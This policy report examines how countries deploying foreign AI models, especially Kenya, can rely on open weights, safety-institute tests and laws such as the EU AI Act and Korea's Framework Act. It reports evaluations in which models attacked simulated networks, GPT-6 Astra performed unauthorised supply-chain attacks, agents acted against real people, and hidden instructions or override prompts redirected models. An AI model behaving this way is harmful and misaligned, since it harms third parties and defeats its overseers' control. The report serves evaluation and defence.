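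The exemption assumes that firms can learn what they need from a published model, but a developer may know about failures that a small firm would take months to discover.

The exemption does not apply to GPAI models with systemic risk, and Kimi K3 is probably one. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time (Zhang, 2026, *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*). At six operations per active parameter per token, its training would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a recent large model. K3 would probably fail the licence test too, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not accept a licence as free and open-source if it requires some commercial users to obtain a separate one.

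Alibaba probably owes no documentation to firms that build on Qwen3.8-27B, unless the Commission designates the model as a systemic risk for other reasons. By the same calculation, a model with 27 billion parameters would need more than 60 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, and the Apache licence has no revenue condition.

The exemption thus covers the kind of model a small company can afford to run. If the Nairobi firm built its assistant on Qwen3.8-27B and sold it to the clinic in Malta, the firm would take on a provider's duties for the system but could not demand the standard documentation from Alibaba.

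### Reliance on Chinese models

Price is an obvious reason to choose a Chinese model. AISI estimated in July 2026 that a test using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Huxiu reported in August that DeepSeek had raised its peak-hour prices by 350 per cent, but a firm that runs its own copy of the model doesn't pay those prices.

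Chinese models accounted for 60 per cent of use on OpenRouter and similar platforms in July, according to a foreign press report cited in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3全面开源*. OpenRouter lets programmers use many companies' models through one account. The figure excludes copies on private servers and most customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Google, and it isn't broken down by country. It shows that Chinese models are popular with programmers who can easily switch, but a health ministry can't use it to estimate how many of its hospitals depend on them.

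Brookings expects cheap Chinese models to remain important in many markets because they weaken the commercial case for a country to train its own. It adds that regulators and insurers may reject a Chinese controller in a critical process, however low its price. This objection is weaker for downloaded weights than for a Chinese API, because a model on a Kenyan server sends nothing to China unless somebody connects it, but the firm running the model must still trust training it cannot see.

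The best Chinese models now perform nearly as well as the best closed models. In July, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed on cyberattack tests like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on a test of practical programming tasks, between GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

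The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the open-weight model GLM-5.2 as a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety.

A developer can try to reduce a danger before it releases the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking material from the data for K3.1 Pro. Unlike a filter, this measure affects every downloaded copy. The model was still considerably skilled at hacking, though. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. No other open-weight model had reached that level.

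### The British and American assessment of Kimi K3

For most open-weight models, a foreign buyer has only the developer's claims about dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 is an exception, because AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. They published the results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

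The testers used two cyberattack tests. ExploitBench contains 41 recent weaknesses in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. "The Last Ones", the simulated company network mentioned earlier, has about 20 computers, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack.

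| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 of 10 | Not stated | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

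The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The institutes concluded that K3 was well behind the leading closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

The one complete attack matters despite the low average because it shows that K3 can break into a small, poorly defended network by itself once somebody has given it initial access. But one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route deliberately built in for the attacker.

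UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, so its overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those of other models. They also switched off the American models' surrounding safeguards to measure their full ability. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, but customers of the closed models would normally encounter those safeguards.

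A hospital in Mombasa can act on these results whether or not it uses K3. Attackers can download the model, so the hospital should install security updates quickly and keep patient records separate from other systems. If it uses K3, it shouldn't count on the model to refuse a harmful command. It should give the model access only to the records and programs the model needs, and no access to passwords.

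The assessment contains no medical or Swahili tests, and it covers only the original model, not later versions or fine-tuned copies. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking covered more subjects, including software engineering, science and mathematics.

### The case for open weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, has the support of more than a hundred companies and organisations. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed a few days after the first group and that Anthropic had not signed. The letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that many independent teams will find and repair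 more weaknesses than a few companies will. Many signatories have a commercial interest because they sell chips, computing or services for open-weight models, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Anyone can inspect open weights, but only in a limited sense. A programmer can read ordinary open-source software line by line, but nobody can tell from reading 70 billion parameters how a model will answer a question about a feverish infant. In practice, inspection mostly means testing the model, along with some research on its internal workings.

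Open weights help a deploying country most with testing. The model file does not change, so a university in Dar es Salaam could test a model's medical Swahili, and a clinic in Nairobi could rely on the results if it confirmed that it had the same file and used the same settings. With a closed model, neither could be certain that the developer hadn't changed something between the university's test and the clinic's use. Open weights also make it possible to keep patients' words in the country.

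Nobody abroad can switch the copy off, either, so open weights are a possible hedge against losing access to closed models. But the owner needs computers that can run the model. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Holding them in memory, before processing any patient's case, would take at least 20 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Zhang puts the minimum outlay at 2 million, presumably yuan, or about $280,000. The Nairobi firm can afford this independence only with a smaller model. One with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at ordinary precision, which fits on two 80-gigabyte processors.

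### The firm's own tests

Before the first clinic uses the fine-tuned version, the firm should run these tests on the complete system, with its own instructions and filters:

- **Missed emergencies:** about 450 emergencies each in Swahili and English, plus cases that mix the languages as nurses do
- **Refusals:** harmful requests that the model should refuse, and questions about overdoses, violence or pregnancy that it must answer
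- **Hidden instructions:** referral letters containing text that tells the model to change a patient's rating
- **Consistency:** the same case several times and in different words

The deployer should test the original model on the same emergencies, because comparing the two models case by case can reveal damage that their overall error rates hide. Suppose the original misses 22 of the 450 Swahili emergencies and the fine-tuned version misses 32. If the models were tested on different patients, a gap this size could easily be due to chance. But suppose they were tested on the same patients, and the fine-tuned version missed 15 emergencies that the original caught and caught only 5 that the original missed. If fine-tuning had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time.

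Computing is a small part of the cost of testing. The large test described earlier, with 23,000 unselected visits in each language, would use about 92 million tokens if each visit took 1,000 tokens and the firm ran both versions. At the API prices in AISI's estimate, that would cost about $1 to $80, or perhaps several times more with a different mix of input and output.

Clinicians cost far more. If a clinician takes three minutes to judge a visit and costs $10 an hour (both figures are invented), 46,000 visits take 2,300 hours and cost $23,000. The firm could instead take 450 emergencies and 450 other cases per language from hospital records, which would take 90 hours and cost $900. But the emergencies in hospital records are mostly ones that somebody recognised. A child with early meningitis whom a clinic sent home may not appear in them, so the firm should spend some of the savings on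 tracing patients who came back sicker.

Checking refusals costs even less, roughly $400. Two readers check each answer from two versions of the model to 291 harmful requests, each posed in two languages. At a minute per reading, this takes about 39 hours in total. The readers need to know Swahili well because the automatic guard was unreliable in that language. When the firm fine-tunes the model again, it can reuse the clinicians' ratings of the cases, but people will have to read the new answers to the harmful requests.

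## National safety institutes and other outside testers

The Nairobi firm can test how well a model sorts patients, but it can't switch off a closed model's safeguards, try the model before release or examine its internal workings. Some outside testers, including private organisations and government safety institutes, can do these things if the developer agrees. The institutes usually have no power to regulate the models they test.

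### How an institute comes to test a foreign model

Schwab and colleagues point out that Britain's AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. It can download and test an open-weight model without permission. Before testing a closed model, it has to agree with the developer on what its testers may see.

At a minimum, testers need to be able to send the model any request and read its answers. They learn more if the developer also removes the surrounding filters or lets them study the model's internal workings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard called AEF-1, which likewise treats open-ended requests as the minimum and access to internals as the ideal. The standard also calls for enough computing power and time, and for testers to be free to choose their methods and present their own findings.

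Testers can have little time with a model. An American executive order from the start of June 2026 asks developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). This testing is also voluntary. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is. A week of testing by a small institute that finds no danger is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

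The tests can be dangerous. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyberattack test. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring tests in real time. By 1 October it could resume most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A country that sets up its own institute will need similar precautions before it tests the strongest models.

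After the tests, the institute reports problems to the developer, which can fix them before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AISI also shares its findings with national security partners and "international counterparts", but does not name them.

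The public sees only part of the results. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) summarises advice from Canada's institute that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as successful ways round a model's safeguards. Partial results can still help foreign governments. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking capabilities that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. Most governments could not use the model, but they could read how it had performed in simulated cyberattacks.

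### Seven institutes compared

| Country | Current name | Budget or host | Testing on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | More than 30 advanced models; a leading role in joint tests |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, launched with S$50 million in 2022 | Led joint tests and ran the models |
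| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Ran its own Japanese test in a joint exercise |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Tested models of different sizes in a joint exercise |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Australian researchers ran their own tests in two joint exercises |
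| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Translated and judged answers; no documented model runs |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | A network of universities and research bodies | Took no part in the joint tests |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has far more resources than the others. It says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing infrastructure, and it employs over 100 technical staff. The Canadian institute's budget works out at about £5 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Staff numbers elsewhere are hard to compare, partly because some institutes draw on researchers from other bodies. Australia, for example, joined the tests before it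 had an institute and used researchers from its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

AISI also has the closest relations with developers. It receives leading models before release and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, says AISI has tested more than 30 models. Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but such agreements do not necessarily include access to unreleased models. AISI appears to have published far more about named models than the other six.

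Several institutes have changed their names. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025. Schwab and colleagues write that Canada's institute is now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, but the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) still used the older name in October 2026.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have an evaluation body, and only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. The others can publish a result or report it to a minister, but they can't order a developer to change a model. The study names ten national institutes, in Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France. These and the AI Office make eleven, so the count apparently leaves out Kenya's institute, even though it takes part in international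 tests.

Governments more often ask organisations to assess themselves than to use outside testers. Of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some allowing either.

### Access that depends on goodwill

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The White House wanted to secure US systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quoted a US official explaining that "they're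 American companies".

The administration had reversed the decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. They note that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and that only legislation could change this. Even a British law might not have been enough, because the companies would then have had to choose between two governments' demands.

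Institutes like the AI Security Institute (AISI) can still do a lot without legal powers. A private warning may be enough, because a developer has its own reasons to fix a weakness before criminals find it. Their staff gain expertise that a government needs to write sensible rules or judge a company's claims. Institutes can also publish unwelcome results. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

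But when access is voluntary, the developer decides which models the institute sees, when and in what form. Kelly describes the September episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A tester who wants to see the next model also has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Adan and colleagues cite research on this pressure, which can affect findings even if nobody censors them. The Astra result shows that AISI will criticise a company it depends on, although outsiders can't know what it has decided not to publish.

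An institute could reduce this problem without new powers by publishing which models it was offered, how long it had each one, whether it could switch off the safeguards and whether the developer asked for changes to the report. A hospital could then tell whether the institute had tested a model and found nothing serious or had never received it.

### The joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Adan and colleagues found three published joint exercises, none later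 than July 2025.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Multilingual test, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Singapore |
| Agent test, July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model, both unnamed | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Singapore for fraud and data leaks, Britain for cyberattacks |

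Most of these languages are spoken in deploying countries. Swahili, for example, is widely used in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, and Malay in Malaysia and Brunei. But the only African languages in the table are Swahili and, from the pilot, Yoruba, so a ministry that needs results in Amharic or Hausa will find none here.

In the multilingual test, the institutes translated up to 699 English prompts into each of nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get round safeguards. Singapore's institute gave them to both models. A third model evaluated the answers, and people who knew each language checked its evaluations.

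*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English. When testers compared Korean with English, 127 attempts to override a model's instructions worked in only one of the two languages, 98 of them in Korean and 29 in English.

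The two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, but the institutes did not disclose which model earned which results. In the agent test, they didn't name the models at all. Their stated aim was to improve testing methods, so they may have seen little reason to rank products. A Kenyan hospital choosing between the models for use in Swahili could therefore tell that the choice mattered a great deal, but not which model was safer.

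The Kenyan team's observations are more useful. The models sometimes mixed Swahili and English, repeated the question or answered a different one. Some gave part of a harmful instruction before refusing, and in one case a model revealed a secret word while promising not to. The judging model also failed to recognise an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. The Nairobi firm could add these failures to its own tests.

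The agent test gave each model tools and 156 tasks in each of the nine languages. Some tasks were harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. On average across the languages, the closed model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the open-weight model about 23 per cent (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

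A model could fail a task by doing something harmful, refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly, so the closed model's 54 per cent failure rate does not measure harmful behaviour alone. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about eight points either way. A buyer can therefore conclude very little from small differences between languages, though the gap between the two models, both now old, is probably real.

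### When the testers disagree

In the multilingual test, the judging model and the human testers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. The judging model often accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though harmful details followed. In Swahili the two disagreed on no more than 5 per cent.

That low figure may understate the disagreement. The Japanese team noted that human testers could see the automated verdicts as they worked, which may have influenced them. In the agent test, the organisers kept those verdicts separate, and disagreement ranged from 15 to 36 per cent for one judging model and from 23 to 41 per cent for the other. It was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The tasks were also harder to judge, so the change in procedure explains at most part of the increase.

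Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their verdicts when they saw the same answer again. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did.

One disputed question in the agent test, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, applies directly to the triage assistant. A Kenyan clinic may consider this an ordinary referral, while a tester elsewhere may count it as a data leak. If the health ministry relied on that tester's pass rate, it would also accept the tester's answer.

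### Who chooses the tests and who runs them

The leading institutes ran the models in all three exercises, and their scoring tools determined how everyone else scored the results. Kenya's role grew from judging Swahili answers to writing ten new fraud tasks and the tools they required. Its staff co-authored both later reports, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

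They found none for Canada either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether the two countries wanted to run models. Four institutes that were not leaders contributed substantially to the design of the agent test, and of those, only Kenya's did not run a model. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish.

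Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing. To study the internals of a large model, it would need powerful computers or a host willing to provide them. Testing triage in Swahili would require only an ordinary API account and clinicians' time, and the institute could do this without waiting for the next joint exercise if the developer's terms allowed it.

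The AI Security Institute reports that France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to first ask what decision a test will inform, then run a small test and do more only if it finds something. For Kenya, the first decision might be which of three models its public clinics should not use.

### Relying on another country's tests

A country without an institute can already read what others publish. Under formal reliance, a regulator would accept a foreign test in place of its own, but no country appears to do this for frontier models. The renewed partnership between Britain and Canada comes closer than most arrangements. The two governments agreed in October 2026 to share information on risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but the agreement does not commit either of them to accept the other's results.

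The technical groundwork is further along. Several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In July 2026, the Network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full ability. The guidance was needed because, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members had to examine how differences in method affected their results in the pilot.

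For example, before Tanzania could rely on a Kenyan test of how well a model triages patients in Swahili, it would need to confirm that its clinics used the same model and settings. It would also need the detailed results and Kenya's promise to report any later corrections.

The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a pass, because a regulator can't recognise a foreign pass if the foreign tester never defined one. Schwab and colleagues found that most rules on evaluation specify a type of test, such as safety testing, but don't set a threshold, a benchmark or a condition for failure.

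AISI shares findings with Britain's allies, but other countries may see only the public version if the results are confidential. Chatham House suggests strengthening the Network so that its members can share information about threats in a crisis, though it notes that the members did not design the Network for political action. Kenya is a member and might benefit, but Tanzania would need a member to pass the information on, which the developer's agreement with the testing institute might forbid.

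Some test results are easier to reuse in other countries than others. If a model can break into a common web browser in London, it can do so in Nairobi, so Kenya gains little by repeating an expensive British test. A British result on medical advice in English is much less useful to a Kenyan clinic. Small countries could therefore leave most tests of cyberattacks and weapons to larger institutes and spend their own money on testing local languages and uses. Britain could use those results in turn, since it has little chance of testing Swahili well without East African experts.

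### Private evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. They can follow the company's work from the inside instead of receiving a finished model for a few weeks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

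OpenAI followed in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access, which could expose problems that a test of the finished model would miss. But a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only persuade the company or publish. A redaction could also remove details that a foreign hospital needs, and if publication is delayed, the hospital might read about a fault months after it started using the model.

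Foreign governments are not parties to these arrangements, so they can expect to read only the public reports unless a law or a separate agreement gives them more. The European AI Office should receive outside evaluators' reports along with the developers' confidential Model Reports. Britain has its own access through AISI. Chatham House reports that by June 2026, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its model for cybersecurity. Kenya's institute could ask for a confidential briefing, but the developer would be free to refuse.

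A deploying country can also look for private evaluators in its own region. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of processor time paid for by a foundation. A South African team tested how well models recognise sentiment in African languages, mainly on its university's hardware. Both teams controlled their methods and results. Other projects depended on free credits from AI companies, which may not be available when the next model comes out.

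Two of the projects ran no models. In one, the company Qhala took an African perspective to criticise HealthBench, the medical benchmark OpenAI used for GPT-5. Evaluators with that expertise could help Kenya's health ministry decide what a triage test should measure. The ministry could then pay an independent team to run the test and require publication of error rates for each named model, which the joint exercises did not provide.

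## Laws that deploying countries write for foreign developers

A safety institute can test a foreign model and publish the results, but usually only a law can make the developer act on them. Few deploying countries have such a law. South Korea has gone furthest on its own initiative, but seven months after its law took effect, only one foreign developer had finished registering a local representative. Most other countries have written rules for their own banks, courts, website operators and ministries, which must then question their suppliers.

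### The study of twenty jurisdictions

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues searched their twenty jurisdictions' laws, guidance, strategies and bills for rules on GPAI. They looked for four kinds of provision: assessment of large-scale risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions (with monitoring for breaches), and reporting of serious incidents. They counted a document only if it defined GPAI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or dealt with risks specific to GPAI. For each relevant section, they recorded whom it addresses and how firmly. They also recorded completed searches that found nothing, and an outside expert on each jurisdiction checked the results.

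The 101 documents identified contain 382 provisions. Only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, are in binding law, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. Another 126 provisions are recommendations from bodies that cannot enforce them.

Even the binding provisions rarely apply to developers. Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in its laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the provider of a GPAI model. Brazil's cover matters such as how courts use AI and who may distribute synthetic campaign material. Schwab and colleagues conclude that lawmakers mostly gave duties to organisations that they already regulated for other reasons. Less than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

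These figures measure how much governments have written about GPAI, not how well they protect people. Each section counts once, whether it contains five strict duties or one vague recommendation. The study leaves out general laws on medical devices or negligence, although a Kenyan court might apply these to a triage tool. It also cannot show whether anyone obeys the rules. The study uses a deliberately chosen set of jurisdictions, so its percentages don't apply to deploying countries in general. Its categories are based partly on EU law, which helps to explain why the EU covers them best.

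The study's results are also already going out of date. It found no general AI statute in Australia, but in November 김 (2026) reported in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* that Australia was pursuing a law to make risk assessment and incident reporting compulsory.

### Whether Korea makes developers test their models

Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU "imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer". They later contradict this by naming Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act on AI as one of two binding evaluation provisions that reach the company that built the model. The other is in the EU's AI Act.

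The abstract is right, because Article 30 is mainly about support. Its heading is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", while Article 32 is headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Most of Article 30 allows the ministry to help companies that choose to have their AI checked. It also requires companies that provide AI for sensitive uses to try to obtain verification or certification beforehand, but the Act sets no fine for those that don't. No one on the research team read Korean fluently, and they relied on AI-assisted translation, which may be why they described this duty to try as a duty to test.

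The study's abstract makes Korea's law look more lenient than it is. Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks. The study counts this as risk assessment and not as evaluation, but a developer can hardly assess a model's risks without testing it. Still, the developer can largely choose the tests, and the Act doesn't define an acceptable result.

### What the Korean law requires

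Korea's Framework Act, often called the AI Basic Act, has applied since 22 January 2026. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so a developer with no server or office in Korea can still have duties there.

The duties in Article 32 depend on how powerful the model is. The Enforcement Decree, which supplies the Act's details, sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's. Crossing the EU threshold is enough to create a presumption that the EU's stricter rules apply, though the developer can rebut it. In Korea, the model must also be state of the art and pose sufficiently severe risks, as Schwab and colleagues explain. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to fall under the EU's stricter rules but would not be covered by Article 32.

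A company with a model that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, manage safety incidents and send the results to the ministry. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that sets out these duties in more detail and sets deadlines for reports. Unlike the EU's Code, the Act does not single out biological weapons or loss of human control. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* predicts that very few models will meet the conditions.

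Other duties depend on how a system is used. The Act defines "high-impact AI" as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in certain fields. These fields include health care and medical devices, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), so a triage assistant in a Seoul clinic would almost certainly qualify.

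| Duty | Who has it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks, report the results (Article 32) | Companies with models that meet the three conditions | An order to comply, then a fine if the company ignores it |
| Plan for risks, explain results, protect users, ensure human oversight, keep records (Article 34) | Companies offering high-impact AI | The same |
| Assess effects on basic rights beforehand (Article 35) | Companies building high-impact AI into products | Nothing, since the Act only asks them to try |
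| Appoint a representative in Korea (Article 36) | Foreign companies above certain thresholds | A fine |

The explanation required by Article 34 has to include an overview of the training data, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, which could help a clinic. But this duty probably falls on the software firm that builds a triage system, because a developer that sells access to a general model is not offering one. If the Nairobi firm sold its assistant in Seoul, it would have to explain training data that the developer may never have described to it.

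The decree eases this problem for the firm but not for the patient. According to IAPP, a company that uses AI needs no separate measures if the original developer has already met its obligations. The exception may not cover the firm's fine-tuned version, because a company that substantially modifies a model can also count as a developer, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that a Korean lawyer at an event in Seoul in November criticised the Act for leaving open who has which duties and how victims get compensation when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

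### A representative in Seoul

Korea already required foreign internet companies to appoint local representatives under its privacy and telecommunications laws, and the Framework Act extends the idea to AI. iNews24's *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026), a column by the lawyer Lee Soo-kyung, sets out the rules. A foreign AI company without an address or office in Korea must appoint a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

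- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million)
- its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million)
- it had at least a million Korean users a day on average in the last three months of the year
- the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order

The representative has three tasks. It submits the company's Article 32 results, asks the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and supports the company's Article 34 measures, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while performing these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the company's own. The company must publish the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address. The representative should be able to communicate well in Korean.

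A Korean hospital therefore has someone to write to in its own language, unlike a clinic in Nairobi. But that person's three tasks do not include answering a hospital's questions about errors. The ministry benefits most, because it has someone in Korea it can question.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) objects that the thresholds single out foreign companies by size. The American think tank would apply stricter oversight only to high-impact systems, wherever the provider is based, which would match the duty more closely to the risk. But a Korean company already has an office where officials can deliver an order, and the representative gives the ministry some of the same access to foreign companies. The proposal would also exempt a developer with no high-impact systems of its own, even if Korean firms built its general model into hundreds of products.

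### Small fines and a year without them

The Act caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the decree sets a flat fine of 20 million won for failing to appoint a representative. That flat fine is 0.2 per cent of AI revenue for a company that just reaches the AI revenue threshold, and 0.002 per cent of total revenue for a company that earns 1 trillion won. A lawyer in Seoul could easily cost more in a year, so a company that looked only at the fine would save money by not complying.

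An order to suspend a service can harm a company more than a fine. The ministry can issue one when a service threatens safety, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). If the company ignores the order, however, the next step under the Act is again a fine of at most 30 million won.

The ministry has also promised not to impose fines until at least late January 2027, a year after the Act took effect. Business groups had asked for more, but the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). Companies have therefore had legal obligations since January 2026 but no financial reason to comply quickly.

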